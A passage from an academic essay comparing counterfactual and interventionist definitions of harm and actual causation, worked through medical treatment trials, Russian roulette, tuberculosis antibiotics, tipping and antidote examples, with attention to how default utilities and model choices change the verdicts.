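Beckers, Chockler and Halpern don't use this rule. They would minimise expected harm, sometimes after adjusting the probabilities to reflect how people treat small risks. But in every row, minimising expected harm selects the same treatment as this rule. Under either approach, an engineer changes which drug patients get by recording the cause of death in the model, or by altering one equation about a combination of events that never occurs.

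Their approach is also sensitive to the default utility. In one of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable but not well, while surgery usually cures the patient but has a small probability of killing them. If the default is full health, minimising expected harm favours surgery. If the default is the stable condition the patient has grown used to, medication does no harm, so minimising expected harm favours it however safe the surgery is.

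Whenever a system picks Treatment 1 over the safer Treatment 2, the expected result is two more deaths per hundred patients. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil think such rules can give nonsensical advice. Suppose someone playing Russian roulette must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun saves the player with probability 1/7 and kills a player who would have lived with probability 5/42. Under a rule that gives such a death twice the weight of a life saved, the player should choose the more dangerous gun.

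Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers look reasonable in a courtroom. In their example, a judge chooses between releasing an arrested person and imposing cash bail, and the bad outcome is a new arrest before trial. The judge may well care more about arrests that bail causes than about those it prevents. That seems right, partly because release is a natural default for a judge, whereas nobody has a reason to treat the more dangerous gun as the default.

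An investment example from Richens and colleagues depends on the default in the same way. Alice has invested \$80 and expects a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up as much as twentyfold, make a trade that adds a certain \$10, or cancel and return the \$80. The default is to leave the investment alone. With $\lambda = 20$, a harm-averse assistant makes the trade, which can't leave Alice worse off than the default. An assistant that penalised the variance of her return instead would never make the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. But if cancelling is the default, the harm-averse assistant with the same $\lambda$ cancels, because any investment might return less than \$80.

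Avoiding harm can require little loss of benefit, at least on the measure chosen. Richens and colleagues applied their rule to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to randomised trials, with a dose of zero as the default. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They also found that a dose below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit.

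### What each group objects to

*Quantifying Harm* calls the no-treatment default "highly problematic" because, under it, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Doing nothing would then be preferable to Treatment 2, contrary to medical practice. This is a fair objection to the harm figure but a weaker one to the decision rule. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so doing nothing beats Treatment 2 only if $\lambda$ is above 3, and it never beats Treatment 1.

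Richens and colleagues can also change the default. If a doctor's guidelines require Treatment 1 and she gives nothing, they compare her omission with Treatment 1 and find an expected harm of 30%. For a passer-by with no duty to the patient, they keep no treatment as the default, and the harm is zero.

Beckers and colleagues had objected earlier that, under the formula, a default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than her illness, the doctor surely harmed her. But the formula gives zero harm if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues answer that every action is harmless compared with itself, and that calling an action the default doesn't mean it is harmless. Someone who wants to know what the drug itself did should compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection, but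 the result then depends on which comparison someone chooses.

They object to counting every option. No patient does worse on Treatment 1 than on no treatment, yet it is said to harm 16% of patients because a rival drug exists. Doctors usually measure a drug's harms against a placebo. If another drug would have worked better for some patients, doctors say the first was less effective for those patients, not that it harmed them.

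The difficulty grows with the number of drugs. With two independent alternatives like Treatment 2, and the cause of death left out, Treatment 1 harms 19.2% of patients. With three it harms 19.8%, and the figure approaches the full 20% who die. Given enough options, nearly every death counts as harm, whether the patient died of the disease or because of the doctor's choice. The result would be stranger still for a drug with a continuous range of doses, since almost any patient would have done slightly better on some other dose. Beckers and his co-authors could leave some options out or lower the default utility, but then they too would be relying on the user's judgement.

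Sawant and Stensrud make a stronger objection when they point out that Richens and colleagues compare each treatment separately with the default. If the default changes with standard practice, separate comparisons can lead a clinic back to where it started. Sawant and Stensrud describe two hypothetical trials for latent tuberculosis. In one, strong antibiotics leave at least half the patients better off than no treatment, and in the other, weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. A clinic that switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would adopt the strong drugs and then the weak ones. But the weak drugs leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment, so the clinic would then stop treating.

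Comparing all the options at once removes the circle, because each gets a single score. But the choice between two options can then depend on a third, as Koch and colleagues show. In a version of one of their examples, three bets each have three equally likely payoffs: 2, 4 or 9 for bet A, 1, 6 or 8 for bet B, and 3, 5 or 7 for bet C. A chooser wants as few of the other bets as possible to pay more than hers. Offered only A and C, she takes C, which pays more than A five times out of nine. When B is added, all three bets tie, so a slight fondness for A is enough to make her take A instead. Koch and colleagues don't regard this as irrational. If she cares about what she gave up, taking C when the only alternative was A is a different act from taking C when B was also available.

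### Comparison actions in a learning system

Like Richens and colleagues, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) use a single comparison action in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from records of past decisions and their outcomes. Li, Wu and Shi subtract from each outcome a penalty $\beta$ times the harm rate, which is the probability that the person would have done better under the comparison action. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would. Using medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

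The user can fix the reference action in advance or take it from an existing policy, such as current practice. Li and colleagues suggest ordering actions beforehand by severity or cost. For cancer, the order might be surgery, chemotherapy and conservative medication, and the user would check whether the more aggressive choice did worse than a milder one. This comparison is asymmetric, because a patient who dies on medication when surgery would have saved her doesn't count as harmed.

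They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. They grouped the drugs into four combinations and used combination 0 as the reference. With $\beta = 5$, and assuming a patient's outcomes under different combinations are uncorrelated given her recorded state, the estimated outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.11 and the harm rate from 27% to 8%. These rates count only patients who would have done better on combination 0, which is itself a treatment. Giving everyone combination 0 would therefore have a harm rate of zero, however many patients would have done better on one of the other three.

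## One set of trial results, many sets of equations

The harm figures for Treatments 1 and 2 were based on the assumption that being robust, resistant and allergic were independent traits. No count of recoveries could have confirmed that assumption. Two people can agree on the variables, ranges, utilities and default, know the result of every experiment they could run on those variables, and still write equations that give opposite verdicts about harm.

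### A coin toss and two equations

Let $X$ be 1 if a patient takes a drug and $Y$ be 1 if she recovers. The exogenous variable $U$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the no-effect model, $Y = U$. In the reversal model, $Y$ is 1 if $X$ and $U$ differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Model | $U$ | $Y$ without the drug | $Y$ with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No-effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
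| Reversal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. A randomised trial would show 50% recovery in each arm whichever model was true, and a larger trial would only make that estimate more precise. Every experiment on $X$ and $Y$ gives the same results in the two models. Yet the drug harms no one in the no-effect model, while in the reversal model it harms half of all patients and saves the other half.

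Suppose a patient took the drug and died. Recovery has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is 1. In the no-effect model, she would have died without the drug too, so H2 fails and the drug did not harm her. In the reversal model, she would have recovered without it, so the drug strictly harmed her. Each model's verdict applies to every patient who dies after taking the drug.

A researcher who could measure $U$ could settle the question by giving the drug to patients with $U = 1$ and seeing whether they die. Measuring $U$ might be possible one day if it is a gene, but not if it just stands for everything about the patient that nobody has measured.

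Both models also assume that $U$ would have had the same value if the patient had not taken the drug. Standard causal models build this in, because an intervention doesn't change the context. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) instead lets the modeller choose how much the actual and imagined situations share, from everything to nothing. If the coin lands independently in the imagined situation, the drug leaves a quarter of patients worse off in both models.

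### The range that two recovery rates allow

A patient's potential outcomes are the outcomes she would have under each available action, and nobody ever observes more than one of them. With one drug and a yes-or-no recovery, they divide patients into four kinds. Let $a$ be the share who recover either way, $n$ the share who die either way, $b$ the share whom the drug saves and $h$ the share whom it harms. A trial measures the recovery rate without the drug, $r_0$, and the rate with it, $r_1$:

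$$r_0 = a + h, \qquad r_1 = a + b, \qquad a + b + h + n = 1.$$

That makes three equations for four unknowns, so one unknown remains free. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $b - h = r_1 - r_0$. The trial therefore fixes the difference between the share saved and the share harmed, but $b$ and $h$ can rise or fall together.

They can't do so without limit. The harmed patients all recover without the drug, so $h$ is at most $r_0$. They all die with it, so $h$ is at most $1 - r_1$. And since $b$ can't be negative, $h$ is at least $r_0 - r_1$. Hence

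$$\max(0,\ r_0 - r_1)\ \le\ h\ \le\ \min(r_0,\ 1 - r_1).$$

Every value in this range is possible. Its width equals the smallest of the four rates in the trial (recovery and death in each arm). The range therefore shrinks to a single value only if everyone in one arm has the same outcome. For the coin, all four rates are one half, so the range is as wide as it can be, from 0 to one half.

Treatments 1 and 2 are for a disease that kills 50% of untreated patients, and 20% of patients die under either treatment. Here $r_0 = 0.5$ and $r_1 = 0.8$, so each treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. If the two potential outcomes are independent, the share is $0.5 \times 0.2$, or 10%. Richens and colleagues calculate 0% for Treatment 1 and 10% for Treatment 2, both within this range.

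Even if we know that Treatment 2 kills by an allergic reaction, we can't work out how many patients it harms. It harms 20% of patients if all the allergic ones are robust enough to recover untreated, and nobody by the but-for test if none of them are. The figure of 10% requires allergy to be equally common among robust patients and the rest.

After treatment, 20% of patients die, and the treatment harms between 0 and 20% of patients. The probability that a given patient who died would have lived without the treatment could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

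This affects the choice made by a system that maximises $U - \lambda h$. With $\lambda = 2$ and no treatment as the default, giving the treatment scores $0.8 - 2h$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and withholding it scores 0.5. Treating scores higher only if $h$ is below 0.15.

Richens and colleagues suggest calculating an upper bound on harm when the causal model is unknown. A system that assumed the upper bound would score the treatment at 0.4 and withhold it, even though it cuts mortality from 50% to 20%. A system that minimised its largest possible regret would treat, because treating could score at most 0.1 worse than the better choice, while withholding could score 0.3 worse. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that choosing among such rules is another subjective decision, which an analyst who works only with averages doesn't have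 to make.

Two members of the Koch team had earlier proved which ways of scoring decisions avoid this problem. Trial data can always settle the expected score if, and only if, the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. A penalty for harm is not such a sum, because it applies only to a combination, death with the treatment and recovery without it. When there are only two options, every such sum ranks them as some ordinary utility over actual outcomes would. So with two options, a system that gives harm extra weight has to rely on something the trial did not measure.

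Researchers often fill the gap with an assumption. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) want to predict how patients would fare with a new diagnostic model that no trial has tested. They assume that a correct prediction never leaves a patient worse off than a wrong one would have. Trial data can refute this assumption by showing that patients do worse on average when predictions are correct. Passing that test doesn't establish the assumption, because some patients may do worse even when the average doesn't.

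### Harm to a patient and harm on average

Sarvet and Stensrud separate two meanings of "first, do no harm". Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse under a treatment than the same patient would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when patients who share the same relevant features do worse on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu(Y^{1}, 1) \mid L = l] < \mathbb{E}[\mu(Y^{0}, 0) \mid L = l].$$

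Here $Y^1$ and $Y^0$ are the outcomes with and without treatment, $\mu$ is the utility of an outcome under a given treatment, and $L$ is the set of relevant features. A feature is relevant if someone measures it before treatment and researchers know whether patients who have it do better or worse with the treatment. Researchers can get both averages from a randomised trial. In the coin example the averages are equal, so there is no interventionist harm, whichever model is true.

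Mueller and Pearl (2022) defend the counterfactual approach in *Personalized Decision Making*. They argue that a personal decision should target the individual, not the group of similar people that averages describe. They also show that combining trial results with records of what patients choose for themselves can reveal things about individuals that the trial alone cannot.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) rework one of their examples, a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease, in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. The figures imply that, in the trial, 51% of men die with the drug and 79% die without it. By the formula above, the drug could harm from 0 to 21% of men.

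Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and 30% of those who choose it die. In every hundred men who take the drug in the trial, then, the men who would have chosen it account for 21 of the 51 deaths. The other 30 deaths must come from the 30 men who would have refused it, so every refuser would die if he took the drug. But when refusers go without the drug, only 30% of them die. The drug therefore harms 70% of refusers, or 21% of all men, which is the top of the range. (The subtraction assumes that men in the trial would have made the same choices as men outside it.)

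Mueller and Pearl regard this as harm that can't be seen in the averages, because the drug lowers mortality by 28 percentage points overall. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the comparison is uneven, since only the counterfactual analysis used the data on what men choose. If the interventionist analysis includes a variable for each man's own choice, the harm is visible in the averages, since the drug raises mortality by 70 points among men who refuse it and lowers it by 70 points among the rest.

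For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, they prove that data of these two kinds establish some counterfactual harm exactly when the data establish interventionist harm in some group. The theorem is about detecting harm. If the reversal model is true, the drug harms half of all patients and neither analysis can detect that harm. Someone who thinks undetectable harm is still harm can therefore accept the theorem and keep the counterfactual definition.

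The critics doubt that such harm should influence decisions at all. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the proposals of Pearl and others "dangerously misguided" and recommend traditional statistical decision theory. Sarvet and Stensrud are milder and say they promote neither approach, but they list several costs of the counterfactual one:

- When the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will in general let more people die than a policy that minimises deaths.
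- Patients almost never learn which of the four kinds they belonged to, so nobody can check afterwards whether the policy achieved its aim. A government that adopts it "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics".
- A doctor who picks either of two treatments that trials found equally good has met the accepted standard of care, although each treatment may kill some patients whom the other would have saved.

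The point about unverifiable kinds seems to me the hardest to answer in public policy, where people can reasonably ask how anyone would know if the policy had failed. It is a weaker objection to using the word "harm" about the past, because courts and families already ask what would have happened otherwise.

Under American malpractice law, liability depends on whether the patient would have been injured without the doctor's act. Sarvet and Stensrud suggest that liability requires certainty about this, and that we can be certain a treatment killed a patient exactly when patients like her would surely live without it and surely die with it. Experiments could establish both facts. However, American civil courts ordinarily require only that the act more likely than not caused the injury. Averages often can't show whether this standard is met, as the treatment with 20% mortality illustrates.

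Richens and colleagues object that averages can't capture what doctors mean by harm. Neither Treatment 1 nor Treatment 2 causes interventionist harm, whether compared with no treatment or with the other drug, yet only Treatment 2 kills patients who would otherwise have lived.

The objection succeeds if the only outcome in the model is survival. But an interventionist can treat death from a drug reaction as a separate outcome and give it a lower utility than death from the disease. Doctors can often tell the two apart by autopsy, and Treatment 1 then has the higher average utility because nobody on it dies of a reaction. This method also counts allergic patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Anyone who wants to leave them out, as Richens and colleagues do, needs to know what would have happened to each patient.

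### Three tuberculosis options in a circle

More data would not remove every difficulty with counterfactual comparisons. In Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, the comparisons lead a clinic back to the option it started with, whichever equations are true. The example uses hypothetical trials, with three options and six outcomes, for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease.

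| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cured, with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cured, without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

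The shares of patients who gain or lose follow from the table:

- **Strong antibiotics compared with no treatment.** The half who reach outcome 5 are better off whatever would have happened to them untreated. Those who end with outcome 2 are better off only if they would have died, which is true of at most 1/6 of all patients. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients gain, and the rest lose.
- **Weak compared with strong antibiotics.** Everyone who would have had outcome 2 is better off. Those who would have had outcome 5 gain only if they now reach outcome 6. Again, between 1/2 and 2/3 gain.
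- **Weak antibiotics compared with no treatment.** A patient loses if she would have kept latent tuberculosis and now has outcome 3. Each of these holds for 5/6 of patients, so both hold for at least 2/3 and at most 5/6. This time, between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients are worse off.

Each switch in the clinic's circle therefore leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off. If the utility of an outcome is its number in the table, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so none of them does interventionist harm compared with any other.

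Full knowledge of every patient's potential outcomes would not break the circle. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients do at least as well as sicker ones under every option. The following version fits the trial results:

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
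| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the clinic's three switches leaves exactly two thirds of these patients better off.

The circle comes from comparing options two at a time and counting patients without regard to how much each one gains or loses, so that escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. The formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss and can't produce such a circle, even if the default changes after every switch. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility, so an agent that gives harm extra weight will leave the default only for an option with a higher expected utility. A series of such switches therefore can't return to the starting option. With the utilities above, the agent would always keep the default, since every switch harms someone and gains nothing on average.

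So the example is a good argument against comparing options two at a time and choosing whichever harms fewer people, but it doesn't show that comparing a patient's potential outcomes is incoherent.

If losses count more than gains, the choice of treatment can depend on the missing equations. Suppose the clinic counts each loss as $w$ gains. If $w$ is above 2, it never switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics. If $w$ is between 1 and 2, whether it should switch depends on where the true share lies between 1/2 and 2/3, which the trial can't determine.

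The interventionist definition gives a consistent ranking of the treatments, but that ranking depends heavily on the utilities assigned to the six outcomes. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics have the highest expected utility at 6, followed by weak ones at 5 and no treatment at about 4.2. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses to no treatment at about 6.7, weak antibiotics at 5.8 and strong ones at 5. Sawant and Stensrud note that every possible order of the treatments results from some set of utilities, even though all these sets rank the outcomes the same way.

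When the only outcomes are recovery and death, and gains and losses have equal weight, counting patients and comparing averages always agree, because $b - h = r_1 - r_0$.

### Whether chance belongs to the patient or the treatment

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, want to keep the extra weight on harm but change what it applies to. They think a rule that gives double weight to deaths caused picks the more dangerous of their two guns because it treats whether the player would die with a given gun as a fixed fact about the player, when it depends on where the cylinder happens to stop.

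They therefore replace each fixed outcome with a probability, called a stochastic potential outcome. Every player has a 5/6 chance of surviving one gun and a 6/7 chance of surviving the other. Switching to the safer gun raises everyone's chance of survival, so there is no loss to weight double, and the rule recommends the safer gun.

Their next example uses the same numbers in a different story. An antidote to an otherwise fatal snakebite works except in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works except in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. Doctors can't test for either condition and can give only one antidote. Whether a patient would survive with each antidote is a fixed fact about that patient. The arithmetic is the same as for the guns with fixed outcomes, so under the rule that gives harm double weight, doctors should keep using the old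 antidote.

A trial of the guns and a trial of the antidotes would produce the same survival rates. The advice differs because the modeller attributes the variation to the spin for the guns and to the patients for the antidotes. Gelman and Mikhaeil regard this dependence on the model as "a feature rather than a bug", because what counts as harm depends on what people think they might control.

The line between the cases is not sharp, as another of their examples shows. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it could choose to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. The numbers determine who leaves under either option, but they are unrelated to anything the company cares about. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest that it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random.

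The verdict in the coin example also depends on what $U$ represents. If $U$ is a gene, the drug harms half of all patients in the reversal model. If $U$ is a fresh toss at the moment of treatment, every patient has an even chance of either outcome with or without the drug, and under Gelman and Mikhaeil's method the drug does no harm in either model.

Koch and colleagues object that the method doesn't give a unique answer. The double-weight rule tells us what to do with outcomes of 0 and 1, and someone has to extend it to probabilities in between. One can halve the gain in survival probability, as Gelman and Mikhaeil do. But one can also write the rule as

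$$0.5\,(1 - y_0)\,y_1 - y_0\,(1 - y_1),$$

where $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the outcomes with the old and new options. This agrees with the original rule whenever both outcomes are 0 or 1. With 5/6 and 6/7 in place of $y_0$ and $y_1$, it gives $-1/21$, and the dangerous gun wins again. They also show that, under mild conditions, the method recommends the same option as an ordinary utility would when there are only two options, so the special weight on harm no longer affects the choice.

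Assuming that the potential outcomes are independent would also give a single answer. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid that allows counterfactuals in a world where not everything is determined. It treats the outcomes of the two guns as independent, as Gelman and Mikhaeil do. Independence is a sensible assumption for two separately spun cylinders, but it is less convincing for a drug and a placebo, because a patient in good general health is more likely to do well on either.

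### Which choices an interventionist still has to make

Gelman and Mikhaeil also discuss an intermediate case. Some headaches are migraines that never respond to the current treatment, and the others respond with some probability. A new treatment helps some migraine patients but works less well for everyone else. Gelman and Mikhaeil would average over chance within each type of patient and apply the extra weight to losses between types. Apart from that weight, this is very close to looking for interventionist harm with "migraine" as a relevant feature.

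The modeller can divide patients into coarser or finer types. If there is only one type, the comparison is between overall averages and does not distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2. If the types are so fine that each patient's outcome under every option is certain, averaging within types changes nothing, so interventionist and counterfactual harm are the same. Between these extremes, the verdict depends on which types the modeller chooses.

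The interventionist definition therefore does not depend on untestable equations, but it still depends on which variables the model includes. In Mueller and Pearl's example, adding one variable changes the verdict from benefit to harm for some of the men. A hospital that records only patients' sex will find that the drug lowers mortality among men by 28 percentage points. If the hospital also asks each man whether he would have chosen the drug, it will find that the drug raises mortality by 70 percentage points among those who say no.

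This is reasonable as advice, since a doctor who knows more about a patient should sometimes recommend something else. An interventionist can also argue that the second hospital's answer is better, because it uses more information and an experiment could check it. But suppose a man who would have refused the drug took it at the first hospital and died. His family will want to know whether the drug harmed him, and it would be strange if the answer depended on which questions were on the hospital's admission form.

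## A withheld tip and an unneeded antidote: the same equations, different verdicts

In the coin example, two people could agree about the result of every experiment and still write different equations. Even agreement on the equations may not settle whether there was harm. Beckers and colleagues describe stories that have the same variables, equations and utilities and differ only in the default utility. They find harm in some of these stories but not in others.

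### Golf clubs and tips

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg use this story to ask whether a theory of harm can distinguish harming someone from merely failing to benefit him. Bradley considered this problem and preemption the two most serious for such theories.

Let $G$ be 1 if Batman gives the clubs away and $O$ be 1 if Robin gets them, so $O = G$. In the actual context both are 0. Suppose Robin's utility equals $O$. Setting $G$ to 1 would make Robin better off, so C1 to C3 hold, and under the counterfactual comparative account Batman harmed him. H2 holds for the same reason. Beckers and colleagues avoid this odd result by setting the default at 0, Robin's utility without the clubs, because nothing in the story entitles him to expect them. His actual utility is not below the default, so H1 fails.

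In another version of the example, Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every past season. A default of 1 now seems plausible, and under that default Batman harmed Robin by keeping the clubs. The same equation describes a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. Waiters in the United States depend on tips and almost always get them, while in some European countries nobody expects one.

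| Story | Default | H1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps the clubs | 0 | fails | no harm |
| Batman keeps the clubs, and Robin is his caddy | 1 | holds | strict harm |
| Batman leaves no tip in the United States | 1 | holds | strict harm |
| Batman leaves no tip in Europe | 0 | fails | no harm |

Any default above 0 gives harm in all four stories, but the quantitative measure sets the amount of harm equal to the default. A faint expectation worth 0.1 therefore produces a harm of 0.1.

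*Quantifying Harm* uses the example of a \$100 restaurant bill, where the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100 and the default is 0.2, for the customary 20%. Alice has only \$5 in cash and cannot get more. If she leaves all of it, she does no harm, because H2 requires a better option and she has none. If she leaves \$1, the harm is 0.04. If she had \$30, leaving \$1 would do a harm of 0.19. A tip of \$20 or more would do none, although by leaving \$20 instead of \$30 she would fail to benefit the waiter further.

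The paper also allows the default to be a range instead of a single number. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring presents costing \$15 to \$20, a present costing less than \$15 harms the child, one costing more than \$20 benefits the child, and one within the range does neither.

A defender of the counterfactual comparative account could say that Batman harmed Robin but did nothing wrong. That position isn't absurd, since Beckers and colleagues also treat harm as morally neutral. But it implies that anyone who keeps a possession harms everyone who would have been glad to have it.

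### A default that changes the treatment

The choice between medication and surgery in *Quantifying Harm* also depends on the default. The paper assigns a utility of 0.5 to stability on medication, 1 to a surgical cure and 0 to death. The patient dies in surgery with a small probability $p$.

With a default of 1, the expected harms are 0.5 for medication and $p$ for surgery. With a default of 0.5, the level the patient is used to, they are 0 and $0.5p$. Therefore, if $p$ is below 0.5, the less harmful choice switches from surgery to medication.

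The figures for a default of 1 count the whole shortfall from the default. The paper's formula, applied strictly, gives lower figures because it also limits the comparison to what the other option would have achieved for the same patient. Medication then harms only the patients whom surgery would have cured, and a patient who dies in surgery loses only the 0.5 that medication offered. The expected harm becomes $0.5(1-p)$ for medication and $0.5p$ for surgery, so surgery is still less harmful when $p$ is below 0.5.

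For any default $d$ from 0.5 to 1, the same formula gives an expected harm of $(d-0.5)(1-p)$ for medication and $0.5p$ for surgery. If the risk of death is 1%, surgery becomes the less harmful choice once $d$ passes about 0.505. The expected utilities are 0.5 for medication and 0.99 for surgery whatever the default, but a system that minimises expected harm would prescribe medication at a default of 0.50 and operate at 0.51, a smaller difference than anyone can measure in what a patient has got used to.

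The default of 0.5 is a historical baseline, which compares how a person ends up with how she was before. *Quantifying Harm* uses a similar baseline in a case where a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five dying patients. The paper concludes that if the default is for everyone to continue in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody.

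That conclusion depends on what "current state" means. The five patients are alive now but will soon die. If the default is their current health, H1 holds for all five, and H2 holds because the transplants would have saved them, so leaving Billy alone harms five people. The paper's answer follows only if the default is the course each person was already on, which for the patients ends in death.

A historical baseline doesn't support the verdicts about the waiter and the caddy either. The waiter has no tip before Batman leaves the restaurant, and Robin has no new clubs before the season starts, so neither ends up worse off than he was. Those verdicts rely on what people in their position usually receive.

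### An antidote with no poison

Theories of causation have a matching problem. An assassin with a lethal poison has a change of heart and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival.

Let $A$ be 1 if the assassin does not add poison, $B$ be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and $V$ be 1 if the victim survives. The equation is $V = \max(A, B)$, and all three variables are 1. With the variables renamed, this is the disjunctive model of the forest fire and also the simplest model of Suzy and Billy's rocks, which includes only the two throws and the shattering. A definition that uses only the equations therefore has to treat the antidote exactly like the arsonist's match. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation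 and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism.

Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, we may set $A$ to 0 although its actual value is 1. Survival then depends on the antidote, so the antidote is a cause. Under the modified definition, we may hold $A$ only at 1, so the antidote alone is not a cause. The antidote and the assassin's restraint together are a cause, so the antidote is part of a cause. Halpern finds this fairly reasonable, since the victim would have died if both men had acted differently. But the match is also only part of a cause, so the modified definition does not distinguish the two cases.

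One remedy is to add a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that people typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee. The actual world contains an atypical antidote, and the world that would reveal the antidote's effect contains atypical poison. Neither world is at least as normal as the other, so the second can't be used to show that the antidote had an effect.

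The other remedy is to add a variable $PN$, which is 1 if the antidote neutralises poison and 0 otherwise. The equations are then $PN = \min(1 - A, B)$ and $V = \max(A, PN)$. In the actual case $PN$ is 0, and the antidote now fails the test for the same reason that Billy's throw did once the model included a variable for whose rock hit the bottle.

| Status of the antidote | 2005 definition | Modified definition |
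|---|---|---|
| Equations alone | cause | part of a cause |
| Normality added | not a cause | not part of a cause |
| "Poison neutralised" added | not a cause | not part of a cause |

The remedies give the same verdict on the bodyguard but different verdicts on the assassin. The assassin's restraint is not a cause of the survival under the ranking either, but it is a cause by itself when we add the extra variable, because we can then hold $PN$ at 0 and put the poison in.

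The two solutions also differ if poisoning is common. Halpern asks whether we would feel differently in a world where people often poisoned coffee. If poison were typical, the comparison world would be more normal than the actual one, and the antidote would count as a cause of survival even on a day when nobody used poison. That seems wrong, because an antidote can't save anyone when there is no poison to neutralise, however common poisoning is. The extra variable gives the right answer whether or not poisoning is common, and Halpern thinks it is arguably the better solution here.

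### Better variables or a ranking of worlds

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue from this example and others that a definition of causation doesn't need defaults. If two stories seem to have the same equations but different causes, they say, the modeller should improve the models. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, calls this the "adjust-the-model argument". Halpern and Hitchcock claim that people who share a model can disagree about causes because they have different defaults in mind. Fischer thinks the argument makes this claim vulnerable as a description of how people reason, since people who disagree may have different models.

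Halpern replies that people do seem to take normality into account, and that normality allows some causes to count for more than others. In one experiment, a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later had none left when she needed to write down an important message. Only administrative assistants were allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the claim that the assistant did. A later study used a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When the professor was allowed to take pens too, the assistant's rating rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed.

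Halpern also points out that no theorem guarantees that extra variables can always replace normality, so there may be cases that normality resolves but extra variables cannot. Under the modified definition, such cases do exist, because no conservative extension can stop a single event from counting as a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock give a case of this kind, in which two bodyguards want to look like heroes. One puts an antidote in their client's drink, and the other then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote. But if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the client dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival under all three versions of the definition, though most people disagree.

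The equations match those of the stolen wallet example, where we held fixed that the accomplice did not steal. In both comparisons, someone departs from his plan. A ranking by normality can still distinguish them, because an accomplice who doesn't steal is more normal than a bodyguard who poisons an unprotected client.

The pens case is simpler, because the problem would not have arisen if the assistant had not taken a pen, and no conservative extension can remove that dependence. A supporter of Blanchard and Schaffer could reply that the assistant was also a cause, and that people don't mention every cause. David Lewis took that view of how people pick out "the" cause of an event. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that judgments of actual causation are useful partly because they are selective, for example in deciding whose behaviour to correct. The dispute continues, and Gallow's *How to trace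 a causal process* (2023) still bases a theory of causation on a prior distinction between default states and departures from them.

### Whether a promise can replace the default

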